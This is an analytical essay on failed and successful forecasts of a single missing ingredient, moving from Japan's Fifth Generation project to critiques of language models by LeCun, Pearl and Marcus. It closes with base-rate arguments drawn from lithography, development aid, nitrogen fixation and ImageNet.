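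The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Japan's computer manufacturers got almost nothing they could sell from it. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that the applications were only demonstrations that nobody had deployed. MITI offered the software free worldwide, but most of it needed ICOT's own machines to run properly. A two-year follow-on project moved KL1 to ordinary computers for another 2.8 billion yen. Ueda's laboratory maintained that version until the early 2000s and then left it alone until 2016.

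### Four explanations

The usual explanation is that general-purpose processors overtook the specialised ones. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, saw a clear shift to general-purpose hardware from 1985 and thought ICOT had not been flexible enough to follow it. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, still believed that specialised hardware should help a logic language, but observed that general-purpose machines may improve enough to make up the difference by the time engineers finish a specialised one. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that Japanese companies had no experience designing microprocessors when the project started.

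The wiring program supports this explanation, because it needed 64 special processors to match one ordinary computer. But there is surprisingly little other direct evidence, and the ten-year hardware project ended without a proper comparison between its machines and standard hardware. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, noted that this comparison was still to come and asked whether ICOT had really needed to build five machines. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, considered the comparison crucial to the future of the results.

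Ringwood also repeats a general warning about special hardware from engineers who had designed a machine for another language, Smalltalk. Each of their clever ideas made some operation much faster, but none significantly improved overall performance.

The rise of ordinary processors explains why nobody bought the machines, but not why AI didn't advance rapidly. If slow inference had been the bottleneck, AI should have advanced once any processors made inference fast. In 2016 Ueda revived the version of KL1 for ordinary computers and found that one core of a modern machine ran it ten times as fast as ten cores had twenty years earlier. Inference had become fast and cheap, but logic programs did not become the basis of generally intelligent machines.

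A second explanation is that industry didn't want the language. Feigenbaum and colleagues said manufacturers lost interest because ICOT lacked useful applications and used only a language outside the mainstream. This is plausible, since adopting the language would have meant retraining programmers and rewriting software. Gallaire thought that logic was the right choice for research on knowledge, but that ICOT should perhaps have done more to connect it with other kinds of software.

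For most of the project, customers couldn't have the language without the hardware, or the hardware without the language, so it is hard to tell how much each held back adoption. KL1 didn't become popular even after it moved to ordinary computers, which suggests that the machines weren't the only obstacle. But the money and publicity had gone by then, so this was hardly a fair test of the language.

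ICOT's defenders often give a third explanation, that the public expected things the project had never promised. Creative Computing (1984) told its readers that the machines would converse with people and understand speech and pictures. Robinson (1983), in *Logic Programming*, apologised to a Japanese audience for speaking English and said he hoped a Fifth Generation computer would help him next time. Yet Fuchi wrote in 1987 that the project did "not directly include machine translation", and the work on electronic dictionaries had already moved to a separate national project.

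The official plan was narrower than the headlines, but the headlines had some basis. Gaines quotes Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the committee that set ICOT's policy, as writing in 1982 that the systems' intelligence "will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". Fuchi didn't disown the larger aims in 1992. In a New York Times story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, he remarked that critics had first called the project reckless and now complained that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals". Overblown expectations therefore explain some of the disappointment, but not why the more modest hope of useful applications failed too.

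Finally, the machines had too little knowledge to reason about. Fuchi's paper lists acquiring large amounts of knowledge as an unsolved problem and points to Cyc as a possible source of common-sense rules for translation. The software for managing knowledge was also less advanced than the rest. Gallaire thought it was complex and needed more testing, and Furukawa wrote that its upper layer was still being built near the end of the project.

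The results fit this explanation well. A theorem prover needs only a handful of axioms, and a wiring program needs only the layout of a chip and some rules for where wires may go. Both programs contained all the relevant knowledge from the start, so faster inference helped them directly. Translation depends on an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, which ICOT had no way to supply, and faster inference couldn't make up for that.

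But a large knowledge base might not have been enough, since Cyc eventually had one and wasn't widely adopted either. The four explanations are compatible. The first two explain why the technology didn't sell, the third why people judged it so harshly, and the fourth comes closest to explaining why faster inference did so little for AI.

ICOT also worked on only one of several possible designs. Another was neural networks, which some people were already proposing as the sixth generation. Ringwood acknowledged that they were naturally parallel and avoided the bottleneck between processor and memory, but objected that they couldn't explain their answers. The programs that eventually translated and conversed well were neural networks running on highly parallel chips. ICOT's founders had correctly predicted that AI would need massive parallelism, but they mistakenly expected it to be used for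 logical inference.

### The participants' defence

ICOT's leaders considered the project a success. In their 1992 *Preface*, Uchida and Fuchi wrote that their researchers had solved most of the technical problems and completed the prototype. Many foreign visitors agreed. Gallaire thought its scientific success was beyond dispute, and Haridi and Sundström said the technical results exceeded expectations, although they considered the project unfinished.

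Some of this praise needs discounting. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, describes the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with one logic programming researcher after another urging them to keep ICOT open. Shapiro was a logic programming researcher himself. The speakers' criticisms of the project are more convincing. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some said that spending so much on hardware had been a mistake.

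The claim that ICOT trained a generation of researchers is better supported. Tick, who worked there for a year, describes engineers from rival companies sharing a laboratory, using electronic mail and publishing abroad, all of which was unusual in Japanese industry in the early 1980s. ICOT also produced an unusually high share of PhDs for Japan, and several of its researchers became professors. Tick admits he can't substantiate how much good this did. He also wonders whether Japan needed a national project to create such networks, and suggests a permanent institute of computer science as a better way to maintain them.

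The work on concurrent languages also had a lasting influence. Haridi and Sundström called GHC a very important step. Ueda traces several later families of languages back to this research, including some for large parallel computers, and quotes a letter in which the computer scientist Ian Foster calls his own language, Swift, "really CLP [concurrent logic programming] in another guise". In *The Fifth Generation Project*, a set of retrospectives by Shapiro, Warren and colleagues (1993), Kowalski credits ICOT with a significant part in developing programs that reason from default rules and hypotheses. These are contributions to computer science, but they are not what the founders had predicted.

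### Meeting the targets with a wrong diagnosis

The Fifth Generation project largely met its own targets, even though its diagnosis was wrong. Its main numerical target was a speed, and ICOT reached 150 million inferences per second. This showed that engineers could build the fast inference the project's founders had called for, but it couldn't show whether speed was the decisive missing piece. Inferences per second measure how fast a machine reasons, but not whether the reasoning is useful or whether more of it would improve anything.

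Ueda calls logic programming the project's "working hypothesis", which fairly describes how it guided research. It gave hardware designers, language designers and AI researchers a common problem, and GHC came out of their attempts to solve it. Gallaire thought ICOT was wise to stick to one approach when so little was known, because work on one part gave insight into others. But researchers who build everything on one hypothesis have few chances to find out that another would have done better. Ueda says that it is almost impossible to compare a real project with its alternatives, and that 25 years were still too few for an academic verdict.

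Smaller comparisons would have been possible, though. Gallaire suggested one in June 1992, when ICOT had already spent most of its money. He proposed that ICOT write an ordinary program, such as a payroll package, with rules that customers could easily change, and compare its development and maintenance time, speed and running costs with those of conventional software.

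## Abilities language models were said to lack

People who say that language models lack something usually find out whether they were right sooner than Lenat or ICOT's founders did, because developers keep releasing new models that anyone can test. Lenat and Fuchi also named ingredients they meant to supply themselves, whereas most critics of language models named something missing from other people's systems and predicted that those systems would get stuck without it.

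### The object on the table

In an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said everybody knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that no language model would ever learn it from text, not even a "GPT 5000", his name for a distant successor to OpenAI's GPT-3.

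LeCun started from the same premise as Lenat, that writers leave out what everybody knows. In the same answer, he described Cyc as a hopeless attempt to supply that knowledge by hand. He proposed instead that machines watch video and predict what happens next, because he thinks babies learn basic physics mostly by watching.

A fair test of his claim needs a model that has learned only from text, and questions whose answers it can't have read. The original example no longer meets the second condition, because the interview transcript explains what happens to the object. But testers can change the scene so that the object hangs from the ceiling on a thread and only just touches the table, or so that somebody jerks the table out from under it.

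ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 after training it on text and computer code, could already answer the original question. This is better evidence about LeCun's claim than anything a 2026 model does, because the leading developers now also train on images. Models have also become much better at such reasoning in general. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice text questions, covers movement in space and time, social situations and trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and the model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model. The two-point gap means little because only nine people took the test.

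LeCun was wrong about the table for much the same reason that Lenat was wrong about hand-written facts: billions of sentences depend on physics that none of them explains. He kept his broader claim that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his arithmetic. A person would need 400,000 years to read a large model's training text, but a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has already taken in nearly 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerve, at roughly a megabyte per second.

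But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. Each moment of vision is almost identical to the last, while people mostly write things down because a reader might not know them. The calculation also doesn't identify a particular fact that text leaves out, which was the strength of the table example. Developers have mostly stopped relying on text alone, so the strict version of LeCun's claim may never get a proper test.

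By March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun's examples had become physical tasks, such as learning to drive in 20 hours, or clearing the dinner table and filling the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can. These tests are much harder to pass than the earlier question about the table, because a correct answer in words no longer counts.

### Causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect, wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018) that systems which learn only statistical patterns "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection". He supported this claim with a theorem. He argued that these systems would need a causal model, a representation of what causes what, to reach human-level intelligence.

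Suppose two lamps, A and B, are each lit half the time, and 90% of the time they are either both lit or both dark. A might control B, or B might control A. No amount of watching would show which, because both arrangements produce the same records. But if somebody switches A on, B will be lit 90% of the time if A controls it, and still only 50% of the time if B controls A.

Pearl writes the chance that B is lit when A happens to be lit as P(B | A), and the chance that B is lit when somebody forces A on as P(B | do(A)). The records determine only the first probability, and adding more of them doesn't change that. Questions about what would have happened, such as whether B would have been lit last night if A had been off, require knowing still more about how the lamps work.

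Language models got around the argument that observation alone can't reveal causes, without refuting it, because their training text includes reports from people who intervened and explained what happened. Medical papers, for example, describe trials in which researchers gave a drug to some patients and withheld it from others. A model trained on these papers can repeat what the researchers learned about causes without having done an experiment.

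A language model's causal reasoning can be tested on causes that people have written about, or on invented cases where the model has to work out the causes itself. In 2023, the two kinds of test gave very different results. Kıcıman and colleagues found in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could say which of two familiar things causes the other, such as altitude and temperature, 97% of the time. The examples came from a public collection, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them before. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin and colleagues gave 17 models abstract statements about which variables were correlated and asked what followed about causes. The models did little better than guessing.

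Leading models don't seem to fail much on simple causal questions now. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made up of questions that people find easy. The Google researchers who built it looked for questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and only 8 of the 544 they ended up with were about causes and hypotheticals. This may be because models now get few simple questions of this kind wrong, or because the researchers didn't write many.

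Developers have also begun to give models something close to the missing experiments. In *reinforcement learning*, a model acts, for example by running a program it has written, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. LeCun had said in the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview that a machine would need to act in order to learn causal models. Pearl was therefore right that watching is not enough, but wrong to expect that systems without an explicit causal model could not answer questions about interventions. His doubt still applies to a policy or drug that nobody has tried, because there is no report to learn from and the model has to reason its way to an answer.

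### Running out of good text

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text that exists. They forecast that the stock of high-quality text "will be exhausted soon; likely before 2026". High-quality text included books, news articles, scientific papers and Wikipedia. They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050. They added that growth might slow unless developers found new sources of data or learned to use data much more efficiently.

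Testing the forecast means asking whether developers used up the high-quality text and whether progress slowed as a result. Outsiders can't really answer the first question, since the leading companies don't publish what they train on. In 2024 the Epoch researchers pushed back their forecast, predicting that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text some time between 2026 and 2032. They had found that carefully filtered web pages could replace curated collections, and that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss. Much of the supposed shortage had come from how the researchers defined "high-quality".

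The second part is easier to check, because it is now 2026 and models have improved greatly. Developers did what the 2022 paper said they would need to do. Alibaba, for example, trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in 2025. Its engineers used an earlier model to extract text from documents such as PDFs, and other models to write mathematics and code for training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also lets a model improve without new human text.

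Villalobos and colleagues were more cautious than a headline about running out of data would suggest. They said that growth might slow unless something changed, and something did change. Human text is still finite, and most of the later forecast's period lies ahead. But people who expected the shortage to stall AI by 2026 overlooked how hard developers would work on a constraint that everybody could see coming.

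### Marcus and the need for symbols

Gary Marcus made the most disputed of the four claims in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would need help from the older methods of symbolic AI. "To think that we can simply abandon symbol-manipulation is to suspend disbelief," he wrote. He had argued for combining the two since well before *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018).

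Marcus defined symbol manipulation as using codes that stand for things and processing those codes with operations like those of algebra. If *x* = *y* + 2 and *y* is 12, then *x* is 14, and the same rule works for any other value of *y*, including one nobody has tried. A word processor can copy any part of any document for the same reason. He thought neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but often do poorly on new ones.

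His evidence was good for its time. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. Networks still struggled with arithmetic. He and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice, and in GPT-3's continuation the person drank it and died. He also thought making models larger was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

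Mathematics should be the hardest test of these abilities, since it requires long chains of exact steps. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

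Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the checks covered whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles and proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, so nobody could realistically have checked the proof by reading it.

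An expert guided Claude for months, so this proof shows what a person and a model can do together. The 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, are better evidence of what models can do unaided. Either way, deep learning was not close to a wall in March 2022. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. He did argue that in the essay, but he also suggested that the returns were already shrinking, which was the claim people could check soonest.

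### Had somebody added the symbols after all?

It is unclear whether language models succeeded at mathematics without the symbolic methods that Marcus said they needed, or because developers had added them. You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus* quotes his view that recent systems, by adding reasoning steps and tools, had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", which combines neural networks with symbolic methods.

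Advocates of deep learning mostly agreed that intelligence involves handling symbols, but they thought a network could learn to do this from examples, as it learns everything else, without built-in machinery. The dispute was therefore less about what machines lacked than about how they could acquire it. Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* also points out that critics had named a different obstacle a few years earlier, the need for huge amounts of hand-labelled data. That objection no longer applied once systems such as GPT-3 could learn from unlabelled text.

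One thing developers added is written-out reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer and reads them back as it continues. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and add them to get 1,692. The network itself carries out each step, although the numbers it writes are symbols. It learned to do this from examples and from training that rewarded right answers, and no programmer gave it a rule for multiplication.

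Code execution supports Marcus's view much more clearly. The model writes a short program, and an ordinary computer runs it and returns the result. The computer follows exact rules that people designed, so it can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Proof checkers such as Lean likewise apply fixed logical rules to every line. But developers only connected the network to these tools and didn't change its internal design to make it algebraic.

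Marcus's 2022 essay counted the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it ran a symbolic search through possible moves "side by side with" its neural networks. That standard suggests that a language model connected to a code interpreter is a hybrid too, and Marcus could call it one without broadening his definition afterwards.

But AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players years earlier, and a deep learning laboratory had built it. If AlphaGo already had the missing ingredient, Marcus was predicting that developers would go on doing something they were already good at. He also remarked that *embeddings*, the lists of numbers networks use to represent words, look remarkably like symbols, so on the broadest reading even GPT-3 had half of what he asked for. The claim has done badly in the only form that makes it a risky forecast, which is that developers would have to build algebraic operations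 into the system and that training larger networks would otherwise stop bringing improvements.

Testing one model on the same hard problems with and without its tools could separate the two readings. If the tools supply the missing ability, the model should perform roughly as GPT-3 did without them. If the model has learned to reason, removing the tools should mainly reduce its speed, its accuracy in long calculations, and its certainty about its results.

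The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provides a rough test of whether language models need a formal proof checker to solve hard problems. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems that worked in formal languages, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 while working only in ordinary mathematical language. These were different systems a year apart, and engineers may have used formal tools to train the later one. Still, the later system didn't need a proof checker while solving problems that defeat most gifted students.

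Forbidding the model to write out its steps would be less informative than it sounds, because both sides expect models to do much worse that way. Critics would say the experimenter had taken away the symbols, and their opponents would say people also do badly at long multiplication without paper.

A better test is to change details that don't matter. An algebraic rule works equally well for rare numbers, unfamiliar names and invented words, while a network that relies on resemblance should get worse as problems become less like its training examples. Marcus cited research by Razeghi and colleagues on how a model's success at reasoning depends on how often terms appear in its training text. If accuracy stays level as the numbers become rarer and the problems longer, the network has learned something that deserves to be called a rule. Researchers can also look inside the network for a general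 mechanism that attaches values to variables. If they found one that nobody had designed, Marcus would be right about what networks had lacked, even though they acquired it in the way his opponents expected.

On present evidence, GPT-3's failures at arithmetic most likely reflected a real deficiency, since models reason far better when they can work through explicit steps. Developers then supplied most of what was missing by training, and used hand-built tools for exact calculation and checking. Both sides of the debate can find support in this, partly because neither said beforehand which result would prove it wrong.

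### Right once and right every time

Marcus also worried about trust, and his record on that is better. His essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. By Marcus's account, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist by 2022. A system that reads most scans well can still be unsafe to use unsupervised, because some scans will be unlike anything in its training data.

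Humanity's First Exam measures this difference directly. It consists of 136 families of four questions. In each family, three questions change the wording, objects or layout of the first (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows a photograph and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

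Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on the exam several times and compared three kinds of score:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96–98% |
| Right at least once in four attempts, by family | 100% |
| Right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5–92.4%) |

Such scores can differ widely. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, it is right at least once in four attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and right all four times with probability *p*⁴. For *p* = 0.97, the first is more than 99.999% and the second is 89%. As in Kremer's product model, with attempts in place of workers, the probabilities of success multiply. In a job with 50 such steps, where any mistake spoils the result, the model would succeed only 22% of the time.

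The best models have the abilities that the exam tests, since they succeeded at least once on every family of questions, but they don't use them every time. Cheaper models are much worse, and one of them was consistent on only 18.6% of families. These figures don't measure an everyday error rate, because the exam was developed from questions that some model had already got wrong. People make careless mistakes too, and some would make at least one in four tries at the neon sign question.

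The three scores also help explain how AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and miscount coffee mugs in the same month. A mathematician with a proof checker needs the model to be right only once, because the checker rejects every failed attempt with little computation. Nobody has such a checker for a photograph of mugs, so the user depends on the model being right every time. This is probably the best argument for Marcus's hybrid. Hand-built symbolic tools let people get trustworthy results from an unreliable model wherever someone can state the problem exactly enough, even though these tools may not have been what let models reason.

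The exam results also suggest that LeCun's general concern has held up better than his example. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model misreads the image at the start, because careful reasoning from a wrong count of mugs still gives a wrong answer. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun said that learning by prediction turned out to be much harder from video than from text.

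*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests the same thing, using a safer method. It aimed to confirm that people could answer its 2,876 visual questions without reference to any model's results, so the choice of questions didn't depend on models failing them. Models still showed consistent weaknesses. The paper describes the skills it tests as a prerequisite for reliable visual assistance, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a whole system was safe to rely on. It also wouldn't settle LeCun's later challenge, because correctly interpreting a picture of a dishwasher doesn't show that a system can fill one.

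## Do past errors justify doubt about new claims?

In 2026 a reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, complained that people who expect powerful AI rarely compare their forecasts with the many failed ones of the past. The reader wanted an argument for why the same blind spots could not recur. People who say that AI lacks one particular ingredient face the same challenge, which can be put as an argument with three premises:

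1. Confident claims that a single ingredient is missing have usually been wrong.
2. Today's claims about AI resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
3. When claims of some kind have usually been wrong, a new one deserves little weight, whether someone uses it to predict a long delay or a sudden leap.

The evidence that past claims of this kind were usually wrong may come from a biased sample. People still discuss Cyc and the Fifth Generation project partly because they were expensive disappointments. Hardly anyone writes a retrospective about a missing piece that was correctly identified and then supplied. A list of famous cases would therefore include many errors even if most claims of this kind were right.

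### Five more cases

Cases from other fields help a little, as long as each is checked for the same things. These are who named the ingredient, when they named it, and which of three claims held up: that the ingredient was missing, that supplying it would bring the expected gain, and that there was a way to supply it.

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had been forecasting the end of this method since 1977. They thought smaller circuits would require X-rays or beams of electrons, which have much shorter wavelengths than light. Their reasoning started from a standard formula:

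smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / *A*

The smallest feature a chipmaker can print is *k* × wavelength / *A*, where *A* (the numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens and *k* depends on things like the chemical coating. In 1977 experts put *k* at about 1 and thought *A* could not exceed 0.167. With the shortest practical wavelength, 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), the smallest feature would be 1.44 microns. They had a good reason to rule out larger lenses. The depth within which the image stays sharp is 0.5 × wavelength / *A*², and chipmakers needed it to be three times the smallest feature, which limited *A* to 0.5/3, or 0.167.

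These assumptions failed one after another. Nikon and Canon made much better lenses, and chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the smallest feature, which allowed *A* to reach 0.5. Better coatings and tighter process control reduced *k* to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research. With both *A* and *k* at 0.5, the formula gives 0.24 microns, a sixth of the supposed limit.

When Henderson wrote, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected chipmakers to reach it within three or four years. They were wrong again, as optical methods carried chipmakers to the 14-nanometre generation, according to the trade site SemiWiki. By then, IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-rays. The rival methods had finer resolution but failed to displace light. Pease recalls that electron beams had made a 10-nanometre feature by 1963. Chipmakers eventually adopted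 extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, about four decades after the first forecasts.

Economists made a comparable claim that capital was what poor countries lacked. Boianovsky notes that later critics traced this idea to a growth equation by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, but quoted W. Arthur Lewis, who in 1954 called a rise in saving and investment the "central fact" of development. In *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, Easterly (1999) describes how the World Bank turned the idea into a calculation, following a 1966 paper by Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout. Its economists multiplied a country's target growth rate by a fixed ratio, usually between 2 and 5, to get the investment it needed. They subtracted what the country could finance itself and treated the rest as a gap for aid to fill. With a ratio of 3.5, a country aiming to grow by 7% a year would have to invest 24.5%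 of its national income. If it could finance 15%, donors would supply the other 9.5%.

Easterly tested both steps of the model. Aid should have raised investment at least one for one, but it did so in only 6 of 88 countries, and 2 of those, Hong Kong and China, had received almost no aid. Investment should have raised growth a year later in roughly the expected proportion, but this happened in only 4 of 138 countries. Only Tunisia passed both tests. If the model had been right, Zambia would have become an industrialised country.

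Defenders of the model replied that investment was necessary but not sufficient. Easterly checked this too and found that, with a ratio of 3.5, only 9% of the years in which countries grew by 7% or more followed a year in which they had made the "necessary" investment.

His tests cover only the short run, and he accepts that investment and growth go together over longer periods. A drought can also cut investment and attract aid in the same year, which would make the aid look useless. So poor countries may well have lacked capital, even though they did not grow as quickly as forecast once donors supplied it.

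In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist William Crookes warned that the world was running out of land for wheat. He calculated that even if every wheat-growing country planted all the land it could, supply would keep up with population only until 1931. To feed people after that, farmers would have to raise the average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre, which would take about 12 million tons of nitrate fertilizer a year. At that rate the deposits in Chile, the main source, would last four years at most.

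Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat can use nitrogen only after it has been *fixed*, or combined into a compound. Crookes wanted chemists to fix it by burning air with electricity. He estimated that with cheap power from Niagara this would cost £5 per ton of nitrate, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

Ten years later Fritz Haber patented a different method, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure. Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, report that it needed far less energy than earlier attempts to fix nitrogen from the air. They estimate that by 2008 it was feeding 48% of humanity. Crookes was right that nitrogen was the missing ingredient but wrong about how it would be supplied. He was also wrong about the date, because by 1931 farmers were growing so much wheat that its price had collapsed.

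The alternating-current motor looks like a cleaner success. Nikola Tesla patented one in May 1888. It used a rotating magnetic field, so it didn't need the mechanical switch that reversed the current in earlier motors, according to the engineering history wiki ETHW's *Tesla's Electro-magnetic motor*. The Henry Ford museum's *Westinghouse Induction Motor, 1888-1889* credits the motor with making George Westinghouse's alternating-current system a real competitor to direct current. His engineers first spent nearly two years redesigning it, according to The Westinghouse Legacy's *World's First Induction Motor for AC Electricity*.

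These accounts explain the motor's importance after the fact. None names anyone who said before 1888 that a motor was the missing piece for alternating current. Without such a statement, the motor's decisive role is not evidence of a successful forecast.

The last case, from AI, is ImageNet, an enormous collection of labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published it in 2009 because they thought image-recognition programs needed far more examples to learn from. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual contest based on ImageNet by a wide margin. But contestants in 2010 and 2011 had ImageNet's pictures too and achieved no comparable result. The pictures became decisive only when combined with a large neural network and processors fast enough to train it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years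 ahead of the earlier trend, though two years of contest results are a very short trend to judge by.

| Ingredient | Who named it | Lack | Payoff | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter wavelengths for chips | Industry experts, from 1977 | Wrong for decades | Untested in that period | Wrong |
| Capital for poor countries | Lewis, 1954; Chenery and Strout, 1966 | Right | Wrong in the short run | Doubtful, since aid rarely became investment |
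| Fixed nitrogen | Crookes, 1898 | Right, but not by his date | Largely right | Wrong |
| Alternating-current motor | No known forecast | Right | Largely right, after a redesign | Not applicable |
| Labelled photographs | Li and colleagues, by 2009 | Right | Right only with other parts | Right |

The result depends heavily on what counts as being right. The claim that an ingredient was missing holds up in four of the five cases, if a late arrival counts. None of the dated forecasts was right about everything, but a claim with several parts fails if any part does. If each of three parts independently had a 70% chance of being right, all three would be right only 34% of the time. The first premise is therefore plausible for the complete claim and much less plausible for the claim that the ingredient is missing.

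### Correcting for the cases nobody recorded

Suppose a historian has found ten confident claims about a missing ingredient, of which three succeeded and seven failed. The apparent success rate is 30%. Suppose also that failures are more likely to be recorded because they make better stories. If 30% of failures and 10% of successes were recorded, the seven recorded failures represent about 23 actual failures, and the three recorded successes represent 30 actual successes. The corrected success rate is 30 out of 53, or about 56%.

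The factor of three is only an illustration. Failures would have to be about 2.3 times as likely as successes to enter the record for the true rate to reach half. Successes could also be the more likely to enter it. Museums celebrate Tesla's motor, and biographers credit whoever named the ingredient that turned out to matter, while people who backed something else in an unread report are forgotten. If successes were twice as likely to be recorded, the same ten cases would give a corrected rate of 18%.

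Ten cases is also a small sample. Even if it were unbiased, three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The historical record can't support a figure precise enough to settle an argument about AI. A better sample would consist of claims collected before the results were known, such as those in every review article from a given year that names one main obstacle in its field.

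Disagreement among today's forecasters is a better reason for doubt than past errors. LeCun thinks AI needs to learn from video, Marcus thinks it needs symbols, Byrnes thinks it needs an undiscovered algorithm like the one in the cortex, and others think it needs continual learning. If at most one of these can be the single decisive piece, the four claims average at most a 25% chance of being right. This limit applies only to the claim that a piece would be decisive, not to the claim that AI lacks it, since AI could lack all four.

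### Whether today's claims are easier to test

One objection to the second premise is that AI researchers have far better evidence than the engineers who named the engine as the bottleneck. In the 1880s nobody could test what a lighter engine would do for an aeroplane, because no aeroplane was otherwise ready to fly. An AI laboratory can add a component to a small model, retrain it and compare the scores within days.

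Yet Cyc and the Fifth Generation project also had working systems and regular measurements. The measurements showed how much of the supposedly missing ingredient the builders had supplied, but not whether it helped.

The lithography experts were in an even stronger position, with a working machine, an exact formula and a record of its performance, yet they kept making the same mistake for more than 15 years. Henderson's explanation is that each number in the formula rested on many assumptions that engineers had stopped noticing. The limit of 0.167 on *A*, for instance, came partly from a type of machine that focused light with mirrors, which are hard to enlarge. Experts had correctly measured what the mirrors could do, but they treated it as a limit on all optics. Machines that used lenses instead of mirrors appeared in 1978.

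Measurements also don't help if nobody uses them. Academic economists had dropped the financing-gap model long before Easterly tested it, but more than 90% of the World Bank's country economists were still using some version of it in the 1990s. He suggests several reasons. The model easily produced a figure that justified aid, and analysts ran little risk in using it because their colleagues did the same. An analyst who built a better model would have done all the work while everyone shared the benefit. Academics got little credit for testing an old model.

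A useful test changes only the named ingredient and then measures the result people want. The Wrights could do this with a glider. AI laboratories can do it, at least in small models, for ingredients they can switch on and off, such as a code interpreter, though large models may behave differently. They can't do it for an algorithm that nobody has discovered, so a claim like Byrnes's is much closer to the old claims.

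Today's forecasters also find out sooner whether they were right, so a claim that models lack something, if it still holds after several generations of models, has passed tests that were never applied to Cyc's diagnosis. This supports the claim only if its author has kept the original wording. LeCun, for instance, changed his examples from an object on a table to loading a dishwasher.

### Doubting the name and doubting the leap

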